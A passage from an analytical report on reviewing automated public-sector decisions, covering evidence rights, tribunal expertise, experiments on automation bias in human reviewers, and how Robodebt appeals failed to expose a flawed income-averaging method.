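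In the simple example, the weights are the model, but in a more complex model a second program usually estimates how much weight each input carries. These estimates are less certain, and different estimation methods can rank the same inputs differently. A reviewer who relies on a list of these estimates should ask how the agency checked that it accurately reflected the model.

The other common form is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the data that would have altered the result. In the example, the agency could say that the claimant would have avoided the flag if she had returned her form on time, because her score would have been 55 points, which is below the threshold. She would also have avoided it if she had not moved. The first explanation makes the system sound strict but reasonable, and it leaves out the move, which counted for three times as much as the late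 form. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) makes this objection to counterfactuals in general, because the organisation chooses which ones to reveal.

### Evidence instead of explanations

Stewart proposes giving people rights to evidence. An explanation is the organisation's account of its decision, but someone who thinks the decision is wrong needs to verify the data, compare the result with similar cases and test how changing the facts would affect it. The American case *State v. Loomis* (2016) shows the difference. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program. Loomis could not find out how the program weighted its inputs or compare his score with those of similar defendants. The state's supreme court recognised the problem but allowed judges to use such scores as long as they were not decisive.

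Comparing decisions can reveal patterns that an explanation of any single decision would not. Stewart cites a case from private employment, in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission showed that the tutoring company iTutorGroup was systematically rejecting older applicants. The pattern was visible only across many applications. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

Stewart proposes a right to test automated systems, called "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the version that made it, and could then submit up to 50 altered sets of facts. If an irrelevant change moved the result across the threshold, the person could appeal on that ground, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. The person would not see the code. A claimant could easily discover this way that the heating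 program counts disability pensions, but would still have to point out that this is contrary to the law. A flagged claimant could not learn from these tests how often flags are right, so agencies would also have to disclose validation results.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025, covering both governments and private organisations. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 per cent), while those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. Four of the losing challengers had received detailed explanations. Among challengers with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference.

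Stewart accepts that the survey cannot show that access causes success. It covers only eleven cases. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and courts may grant access more readily to people who already have a strong case. One researcher did all the coding and counted a case as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, which partly measures how strong the case was to begin with. The argument that reviewers need evidence does not really depend on the survey, because nobody can check a calculation without knowing what went into it.

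Dutch courts reached a similar view through environmental law. Authorities used a program, AERIUS, to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature areas, and relied on the results when granting permits. In May 2017 the country's highest general administrative court, the Raad van State (2017), examined the choices, data and assumptions behind the scheme. According to *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019), the court saw a risk that outsiders could not check the partly automated decisions, which would put the parties on an unequal footing and make the court's own review harder. According to Ferrari Zumbini, Dutch case law now requires authorities to disclose the relevant data and assumptions, including the inputs about the individual.

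Sales proposes adjusting existing procedure in Britain so that claimants get evidence sooner. Government bodies already owe courts a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the relevant facts even when these hurt their case. Sales thinks this duty should begin before a claim over an automated decision starts, because a claimant needs to know how the system works to persuade a court that there is an arguable case. Sales also argues that courts should be more willing to extend the usual three-month time limit. If there are signs of a fault that goes beyond one case, the agency, which holds the information, should have to explain how the system works.

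### Trade secrets and security

Suppliers object that disclosure would reveal their trade secrets. But much of the evidence a reviewer needs, such as the claimant's own data, the output, the date of the last update and the error rates, reveals little about how a supplier built its product. For the code, Sales suggests confidentiality rings, in which a small group of named lawyers and experts sees the material and may not pass it on. Courts already use these rings in patent and competition cases. They protect the supplier, but they are expensive, and a claimant without a lawyer has no one who can join the ring on their behalf.

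Some countries give more weight to openness. Ferrari Zumbini reports that France has treated the source code of government algorithms as an administrative document since 2016, and that its courts do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information when an algorithm affects decisions about individual rights. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a non-profit, the code of BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for a subsidy on electricity bills. Lower courts had refused, citing intellectual property and security. Ferrari Zumbini doubts that code alone is enough, because an agency can overwhelm people with technical material they cannot interpret. A specification and a set of test results will usually be more useful to a reviewer than the code itself, but an expert may need the code to confirm that the specification is accurate.

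An agency can also avoid much of the conflict by securing access for reviewers in its purchase contract. If it does not, there is a good argument that the agency, not the claimant, should bear the consequences. In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of facial recognition in South Wales, the manufacturer had refused for commercial reasons to reveal details that would have allowed tests for bias by race or sex. The Court of Appeal called the refusal understandable but held that the police still had their own legal duty to investigate possible bias.

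Disclosing how a system works could help people cheat. This is a weak reason to withhold eligibility rules, which should match published law anyway. It is a stronger reason to withhold details of fraud models, since someone who knows that a late form adds 10 points will send it on time. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud systems, and argues that a limit of 50 queries would stop anyone from reconstructing the model. An organised group might get around the limit by pooling its members' queries, so the restriction to representatives is probably the more important safeguard. Agencies could also cheat, by making a test copy behave better than the live system. Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators, with penalties like those for rigging car emissions tests. These risks do not justify keeping error rates secret, because knowing that 22 per cent of flags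 are right does not help anyone avoid being flagged.

### Who can read the records?

Judges regularly review decisions on subjects they do not understand. Their task is to decide whether the agency reached a lawful decision, which includes assessing whether its research was sound. They do not need to know how many birds a wind turbine kills, as Van Amerongen and Kegge (2019) point out in *De Gedragscode voor deskundigen in het omgevingsrecht*, a study of experts in Dutch environmental law. Still, it is hard to assess research without knowing the field. Tribunals can get help in several ways, which suit different questions.

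Training is the only option that can reach every reviewer, including the officials who do internal reviews. Alshehri recommends teaching judges the legal issues along with some basic coding. In a survey that Alshehri cites, judges saw the value of understanding AI's legal implications but had limited interest in the technology. Coding may indeed be of limited use to reviewers, since most of the six questions require legal reading and careful work with a file, and a reviewer will use the arithmetic of the fraud example far more often than a programming language. However, a short course won't teach anyone to judge whether developers validated a complex model properly, and it may leave some reviewers overconfident.

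A tribunal can also include an expert as one of its members. A judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability have long heard British disability-benefit appeals together, and technically qualified judges sit beside lawyers in Europe's Unified Patent Court. A data scientist could do the same in appeals about risk scores. Such a member can ask the agency's witnesses the right questions during the hearing, and the claimant pays nothing extra. However, the tribunal pays for another member at every hearing, even if the only dispute is about a date of birth. The expert might also persuade the other members in private with an opinion that neither side has heard. For the hearing to be fair, the tribunal has to raise the point openly and let both sides respond.

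Sending technical cases to a small specialist panel reduces the expense. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal works this way, with economists and accountants among its members. A panel that hears every appeal about one system is also more likely to recognise a recurring fault. But someone has to identify the technical cases first, and a claimant who has only been told "not eligible" may not know that her case is technical.

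Dutch administrative courts can appoint an independent expert under article 8:47 of the General Administrative Law Act. In environmental cases this is nearly always the StAB, a specialist advisory body established by statute, which is also a working example of a shared technical unit. Van Amerongen and Kegge find that the Raad van State tends to call on it in large planning disputes, matters of great public interest and technically complex cases, such as the 2017 nitrogen cases. Appellants do not always need to pay for their own report first, because well-reasoned doubts about the agency's research can be enough. In one case about pesticide spraying near orchards, a council argued that the appellants' toxicologist lacked the right expertise, but the StAB considered him qualified and the court agreed. However, the Raad van State has been appointing experts less and less often.

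In 2019 Sales proposed a comparable unit for algorithms, a commission of technical experts assisted by lawyers and ethicists. He said that it would not be cheap but that the cost would be proportionate to the risks (National Technology News' *Judge warns of public service algo dangers*). His 2025 lecture mentions that courts might refer cases to such a body when they suspect a systemic fault. The unit could examine a program once and reuse what it learned in later appeals, whereas separate experts would start again each time. However, a mistake by the unit could affect all of those appeals. A unit that also advised agencies on building their systems would have a conflict of interest.

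Reliable figures on the cost of experts and litigation are scarce. Alshehri's review of British cases and reports finds repeated complaints about the expense, but no document that quantifies it. Some appellants will look for a cheaper alternative to an expert. According to Omgevingsweb (2026), the Raad van State held in its first ruling on ChatGPT that the chatbot could not yet replace an expert, but did not rule out its use. The case for allowing AI is strongest for work that others can easily check, such as comparing a rule specification with a statute.

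A reviewer who gets expert help risks simply accepting what the expert says. Ouwehand (2024), in *Toetsing van deskundigenadviezen door de bestuursrechter*, reports that Dutch judges very rarely depart from the advice of an expert they have appointed, and usually adopt it without further reasoning. The study draws on about 300 published rulings, which may not be representative, and judges may often be right to agree if the court chose the expert well. But Ouwehand also describes psychological research on authority bias, the tendency to find a claim more convincing because an authority makes it. People influenced this way often believe that the content persuaded them. The less people know about a subject, the less likely they are to analyse what they hear.

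Choosing a well-qualified expert does not solve this. Ouwehand discusses a proposal by the Dutch scholars Giard and Merckelbach that judges focus on how the expert obtained the knowledge. A judge can ask whether the method can show cause and effect, and whether someone else repeating it would get the same result. For a fraud model, the judge could ask how many claims the expert checked, how the expert chose them, and whether they included any the model had not flagged. If the expert looked only at flagged claims, the judge cannot learn from the report how much fraud the model misses.

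## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A reviewer who has the right records still has to notice an error and be willing to correct it. Legislators who require human oversight of automated decisions assume that people will do both. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher read a pupil's exercise and a list that marked its five answers right or wrong, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, the pupil had four right answers and deserved 8, and in the lenient version, the pupil had one and deserved 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the suggested mark and told the others that an AI grader had.

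When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 marks from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 for those who thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 marks (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent before adjustment. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 marks with a colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label. That difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of around half a mark in either direction.

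The result for harsh marks matters more for appeals, because a harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal. However, the label explains only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague also left nearly half of the three-mark error in place, even though the marking only required counting. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, but the study had no comparison group that marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark.

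The effect of the AI label was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not significant among the others. Some of the estimates overlap, so the groups may not really differ. Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers answered questions about competence after marking, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the AI.

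### Effort, attitudes and overconfidence

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) studied how much having to correct an error discourages people from flagging it. They showed 2,784 American online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong, and half of them also had to type the correct figure for each one they flagged. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

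People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In a benefits office, the two kinds of mistake would not be equally serious, because a missed error can leave someone without money for food, while a false correction usually costs the agency a payment.

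About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong.

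The type of error made a much bigger difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke the definitions in their instructions. Catching the first two kinds of error is like checking a claimant's income against a payslip, while catching the third is like noticing that a program applies the wrong definition of income, which is the kind of error that affects the most people.

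Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can also use AI too little. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether each of 30 statements was true. Participants could search the web, and they saw the probability of truth that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, assigned to each statement. They got 73.5 per cent right, about the same as the AI alone (73.3 per cent), although they had more information than it did. People added a lot when the AI was unsure, and were right 62 per cent of the time when it gave a probability of 50 per cent. But when the AI's probability was below 33 or above 69 per cent, they would have done better to copy it. They trusted their own judgement too much. For example, 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it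 was true than when the AI was undecided.

In a second round, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work. People were right 68.9 per cent of the time on their own and 72.3 per cent with the AI's help. Accuracy rose to 74.9 per cent when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, people should decide far fewer cases and would add almost nothing to accuracy. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional radiologists make a similar mistake by giving AI predictions too little weight. As a result, the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did.

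The case for automating confident decisions depends on the AI being calibrated, which means that about 80 per cent of the statements it rates at 80 per cent are true. Much government software does not estimate its uncertainty at all. The city's heating program wrongly refuses disability pensioners, and these refusals are presented with the same certainty as its correct refusals of people with high salaries, so automating every "confident" result would automate all of its mistakes.

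### Officials who disagreed with the score

Earlier experiments in the Netherlands found no sign of automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people to act as members of a school board and end the contract of one of three teachers. One teacher had the lowest predicted-performance score, but a personnel officer had given a different teacher the worst evaluation. All participants read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate, but some read that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had. The table gives the share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

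| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---:|---:|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among civil servants is statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm used nationality to help select families for checks. Many of them mentioned the scandal. The source of the score made no significant difference among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, so the result may reflect the scandal more than how civil servants generally treat algorithmic scores.

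In the second and third experiments, the researchers also gave some of the low-scoring teachers a Moroccan surname. Citizens of Dutch descent followed the low score in 12.3 per cent of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The evidence is weak because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in just the predicted direction. Civil servants followed the score less often for teachers with a Moroccan name (5.0 per cent) than for those with a Dutch one (8.3 per cent). If the citizens' result is real, human review can add bias, because reviewers are more likely to accept a score that fits a stereotype.

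The best evidence that officials can disregard a wrong score comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, the system miscalculated some information about families' histories and displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers followed the score less often when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), the workers could see the correct history in the agency's data systems and had long experience of screening calls without a score.

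Two randomised trials in child protection suggest that officials who keep their discretion can make good use of a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave some workers in a sample of 4,681 access to an algorithm, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. In a trial of 4,752 referrals, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and that later reports of maltreatment fell. These outcomes are more convincing than survey measures, but neither result shows how often the officials caught a wrong score.

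### Why the findings differ

Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a system decides 95 of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer changes ten of its decisions, two of which were wrong. She has overturned eight correct decisions and missed three errors. One researcher could report that she relies on the system too little and another that she relies on it too much, but both findings would reflect her difficulty in telling which decisions are wrong.

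Independent information helps reviewers catch errors. The hotline workers had the correct family history, and the Dutch participants had a written evaluation that clearly contradicted the score. But the Greek teachers had a complete answer key and still left much of the error uncorrected. One possible reason is that the Dutch participants had to choose between two sources, whereas a teacher could compromise by raising a 5 to a 6 or 7. Many benefit decisions are all-or-nothing, but decisions about levels of care and amounts of debt allow the same compromise.

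Participants in all these experiments were free to disagree with the system, unlike the Australian aged-care assessors. Reviewers need this freedom to scrutinise decisions, but it does not guarantee that they will. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) summarises earlier research that found over-reliance even among people who kept formal authority over the decision. Extra effort also discourages disagreement, as it did when participants had to type corrections, although hotline workers still disagreed when they needed a supervisor's approval.

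The evidence on experience is less consistent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that newer hotline workers followed the risk score more closely than senior colleagues who had made decisions before the tool was introduced. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four tested experts on tasks similar to their normal work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. However, the Greek teachers were also experts doing a familiar task, and they were still affected, regardless of how long they had taught. The difference among hotline workers may also disappear once the senior staff retire, because nobody left in the office will have learned the job without a score.

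In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. An error is therefore likely to influence them most when it produces an extreme score.

### Designing the review

Reviewers could form their own view before they see the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants. They made some people decide first, made others wait for the AI's suggestion, and let others see it only on request. Taken together, these designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than when a suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, but participants most disliked the designs that worked best. An appeal reviewer usually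 knows the outcome already, because the claimant is challenging it. An agency could still hide the score and the first official's reasoning until the reviewer has recorded provisional findings on the facts, though this approach is apparently untested.

Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes seems to make them check more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to select job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read about possible system errors checked more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose better applicants, though this is a correlation. The evidence for disclosing specific error rates is less encouraging. The Dutch participants mostly ignored a score that they had been told was 95 per cent accurate, and the American fact-checkers were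 given a separate probability for every statement but misused them. It might help more to tell reviewers where a system fails, for instance that only 7 per cent of its fraud flags on self-employed people are right, but this needs testing. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the Greek experiment, says in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is still developing a training programme.

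Correcting an error should take no more work than accepting one. The typed-correction experiment suggests that officials would miss more errors if they had to give written reasons only for overriding the system, which is the rule many agencies would naturally adopt. An agency could ask for an equally short reason whether the official agrees or overrides, so that agreeing is no longer easier. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether an output is right and another make the corrections. They did not test this, and it would be awkward in a hearing, where the tribunal that finds the error normally has to decide what replaces it.

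Agencies could also plant test errors, as airports do when they insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank individual reviewers but precise enough to show that a whole team misses many errors. The test must also include correct decisions, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Agencies would also have to remove the planted cases before they reached a real claimant. The method is apparently untested in reviews of benefit or visa decisions.

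Evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they spend longer on each case is suggestive at best. In the emissions experiment, time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After controlling for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment didn't assign time at random, so slower participants may have done better because they were more careful people. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people anchor more on an AI's suggestion when they have little time. A minimum time per case would prevent an official from confirming 400 refusals in an afternoon, but it wouldn't ensure that the official spent that time reviewing the file.

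### How far do these tasks resemble appeals?

Errors were common in these experiments. Every suggested mark in the Greek study was wrong, as were four of the seven scored figures in the emissions study. But an official who signs off all of a system's decisions may see only a few errors a week, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

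Appeals are closer to the experiments in this respect, because people who appeal often have a reason to think the decision is wrong. The share of decisions that are wrong makes a large difference to what a review achieves. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong decisions and mistakenly changes 10 per cent of right ones. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 decisions taken from all decisions and 1,000 under appeal, assuming that 5 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second are wrong.

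| | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Checking every decision | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Hearing appeals | 400 | 240 | 60 | 220 |

The same reviewer more than doubles the number of errors in the first case and nearly halves it in the second. In practice, officials who check every decision change far fewer than 10 per cent of the right ones. This is probably because they rarely disagree with the system, which means they also miss more errors.

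Appeals also differ from the experiments in ways that should help the reviewer. A claimant can point out what is wrong and bring a document to prove it. The reviewer can ask questions, adjourn, and spend hours on a file instead of a minute, and usually has to write reasons that a court may read. Other differences make the task harder. Claimants without a lawyer may not know which part of the decision to attack, and an internal reviewer may hesitate to contradict a colleague or a system the agency has paid for. The law is also more complicated than the definitions that most participants in the emissions study failed to apply. None of the experiments observed tribunal members or internal reviewers deciding real appeals, so their percentages are not reliable estimates of how many errors an appeal system misses. Megalokonomou says the effectiveness of human oversight "tends to get assumed instead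 of being tested" (Monash University, *AI blind spot*, 2026).

### A right to a human decision, or to a good machine?

If people often miss errors, a right to have a human decide may be worth less than it seems. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for it: that it would make decisions more accurate overall, that people need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that machine decisions harm others. He concludes that none of them justifies the right. Human officials also make mistakes, generalise from past cases and give reasons that may not be the real ones. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". They could enforce this right in court, and it would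 also address discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

The fact-checking results support Huq where a model is accurate and well calibrated, so that its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Adding a person to every decision would then cost money and introduce errors. But a well-calibrated model can still flag a woman because a clerk mixed up two files, and she needs a person to check hers. Calibration also means little for software that applies coded rules.

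Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for a right to challenge automated decisions. This fits the evidence better than having a person sign off on every case, because reviewers would see fewer decisions, a larger share of them wrong, and would have the claimant's own information. It is also compatible with much of Huq's proposal, since an agency could automate the first decision and still have people hear the challenges.

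Another objection applies even if the system is accurate. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement, which a machine cannot be. Experiments cannot refute this objection, which seems strongest for criminal punishment and fairly weak for a heating allowance, where most claimants would presumably prefer a quick, correct payment to a slow one decided by a person.

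Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies require of them, and that having a human in the process can make a faulty system look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it uses an algorithm. The agency could test this by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Huq's right needs similar evidence from the agency, because a claimant who sees only her own case cannot show that a model is badly calibrated.

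## How much systematic error do individual appeals reveal?

A single claimant cannot tell whether the fault in her case affects anyone else, but a tribunal that hears hundreds of similar cases may notice a pattern. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a tribunal member ruled the central method unlawful about six months after the full launch, but the scheme ran until 2020.

### How averaging created debts

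People on Australian benefits who also work must report their income every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's income. The tax office holds employers' records, but these may give only one total for many months of work. Kyrou (2024), the judge who heads the Administrative Review Tribunal, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's true income for each one.

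For example, a student might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights while off benefits, then have no work for the other 13, claim benefits and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads her $26,000 for the year over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 (invented figures), the program calculates that the agency overpaid her by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in all, although she owes nothing. The department also added a "recovery fee" of 10 per cent, which brings the bill to $5,720.

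The yearly total in this example is correct, so checking it against the employer's records would not expose the mistake. Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging can also hide real overpayments. If the student had earned and concealed $2,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and earned nothing in the others, averaging would have found only half of that income.

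Before Robodebt, officers used the same tax data to select the files most likely to contain an overpayment, then often asked the recipient and the employer for details. They raised about 20,000 debts a year this way. Under Robodebt, the department stopped investigating, left recipients to disprove the averaged figure, and raised 20,000 debts a week. If someone did not reply, or gave an explanation it found unsatisfactory, the department assumed a debt and began collecting it. It could deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors. Its own lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

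### One debt in 2,000

Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and estimates that only one in 2,000 of the faulty decisions reached external review. This figure was hard to obtain because nobody had labelled the Robodebt cases. For the royal commission, officials had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. They could not feasibly do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked for one, lost and gave up.

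The royal commission's figures include 545 tribunal decisions on averaging between 2016 and 2022, which would be closer to one for every 1,500 debts. The two counts probably cover slightly different cases. On either count, appeals directly corrected almost none of the debts.

Appeals could still have been enough to reveal the fault in Robodebt, which was unusually easy for a tribunal to find. About 400 cases reached the tribunal, one for every 2,000 debts, and the same method was at issue in all of them. A smaller fault would be much harder to see. If people appeal independently of each other at this rate, there is a 61 per cent chance that a fault affecting 1,000 people will never reach the tribunal. A fault affecting 10,000 people would produce about five cases, and five different members might hear them without anyone noticing that the cases were connected.

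### Why the tribunal's rulings did not stop the scheme

Most people never reached the tribunal. The department first made them ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, which the statute did not require. They then had to go through an internal review by an authorised review officer, which it did require. The department allowed itself 49 days for this review and often took much longer. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, told the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

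Some people could not even complete these steps. Carney describes a deliberate practice of refusing to make a final decision, or delaying it when someone pressed for one. Without a formal decision, a person had no right to go to the tribunal, and the department had no duty to tell them about the tribunal. They could only keep arguing with the department or give up.

Those who did reach the tribunal usually won. In 431 of the 545 decisions, members questioned the legal basis for using averaging as proof of income or debt, and they accepted it in about 114. Carney, then a tribunal member, made one of the earliest rulings against the department in March 2017, holding that an average could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions and did not address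 whether averaging was lawful.

The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge this ruling, and it did not appeal against any of the others. It kept using averaging, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected it. Lawyers call this administrative non-acquiescence, where an agency obeys a ruling in one case but does not apply it to others. Tribunal rulings do not bind later tribunals as a court's would, so an agency that faces conflicting rulings has some excuse for waiting. But the department could have asked for an authoritative answer. A Federal Court judge later said, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the rulings or by appealing to a court.

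The tribunal's first tier sat in private, normally with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would usually have made the dispute public. In a May 2018 recommendation, the department argued against one such appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The department also failed to mention the earlier rulings in new cases, so each applicant had to make the argument from scratch. Its secretary, whom the law required to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, did not hear about the rulings.

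A court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. Even the experienced lawyers who brought the court challenges did not fully know how the method worked, because the government had kept the details secret. Carney compares this with a 1977 High Court case about unemployment benefits for school leavers, which took only months.

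### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Agencies and journalists often use the share of appeals that succeed as a measure of how well a system works. That share also depends on who appeals. Let *e* be the proportion of all decisions that are wrong, a_w the proportion of wrongly decided people who appeal, and a_r the proportion of rightly decided people who appeal. If the reviewer corrects every error and changes nothing else, then

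overturn rate = e·a_w / (e·a_w + (1 − e)·a_r)

The top line is the number of wrong decisions that people appeal, and the bottom line is the total number of appeals. The table compares two imaginary agencies that each make 100,000 decisions.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| Wrongly decided people who appeal and win | 200 (2%) | 200 (20%) |
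| Rightly decided people who appeal and lose | 180 (0.2%) | 198 (0.2%) |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions nobody corrects | 9,800 | 800 |

Agency A makes ten times as many mistakes as the other agency, but someone who had only the appeal statistics could not tell them apart. Each has about 400 appeals, and roughly half succeed.

The appeal rate among people who receive wrong decisions can easily vary this much. People are less likely to dispute a small debt than the loss of their whole income, and they cannot dispute an error they do not understand. Carney draws on research into "administrative burden", the effort and distress of dealing with a government program. This burden falls hardest on people with the fewest resources. A fault that mainly affects them could produce few appeals and look minor in the statistics.

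The success rate has other weaknesses as a measure. An agency can lower it by conceding its weakest cases before a hearing. A tribunal may also change a decision that was reasonable on the evidence the official had, because the applicant has since found new evidence, such as a payslip.

The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a decision is wrong, multiplied by a_w/a_r, the ratio of the appeal rate for wrong decisions to the rate for right ones. The formula can therefore be used to estimate the error rate, but only if this ratio is known, and appeals data do not include it. For averaging, the odds of success were 431 to 114, an overturn rate of 79 per cent. If people had been equally likely to appeal wrong and right decisions, the error rate would also have been 79 per cent. If they had been ten times as likely to appeal wrong ones, it would have been 27 per cent, and if a hundred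 times as likely, about 4 per cent.

None of these estimates is right for Robodebt, because the tribunal did not correct every error. Kyrou says the law allowed averaging only as a last resort in very rare circumstances, so almost all the averaged debts lacked a legal basis, even if some people did owe money when their debts were calculated properly. When nearly every decision under appeal is faulty, the overturn rate mostly measures how often reviewers notice the fault. The 79 per cent is better evidence about the tribunal members than about the scheme, and suggests they missed the fault in about one case in five.

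A sharp rise in an agency's overturn rate is still worth investigating, particularly if it follows a software change. But the rise could mean that the system got worse, that people who received wrong decisions found it easier to appeal, or that the tribunal changed its view of the law. The agency has to look at the cases to find out which.

### Australia's repair

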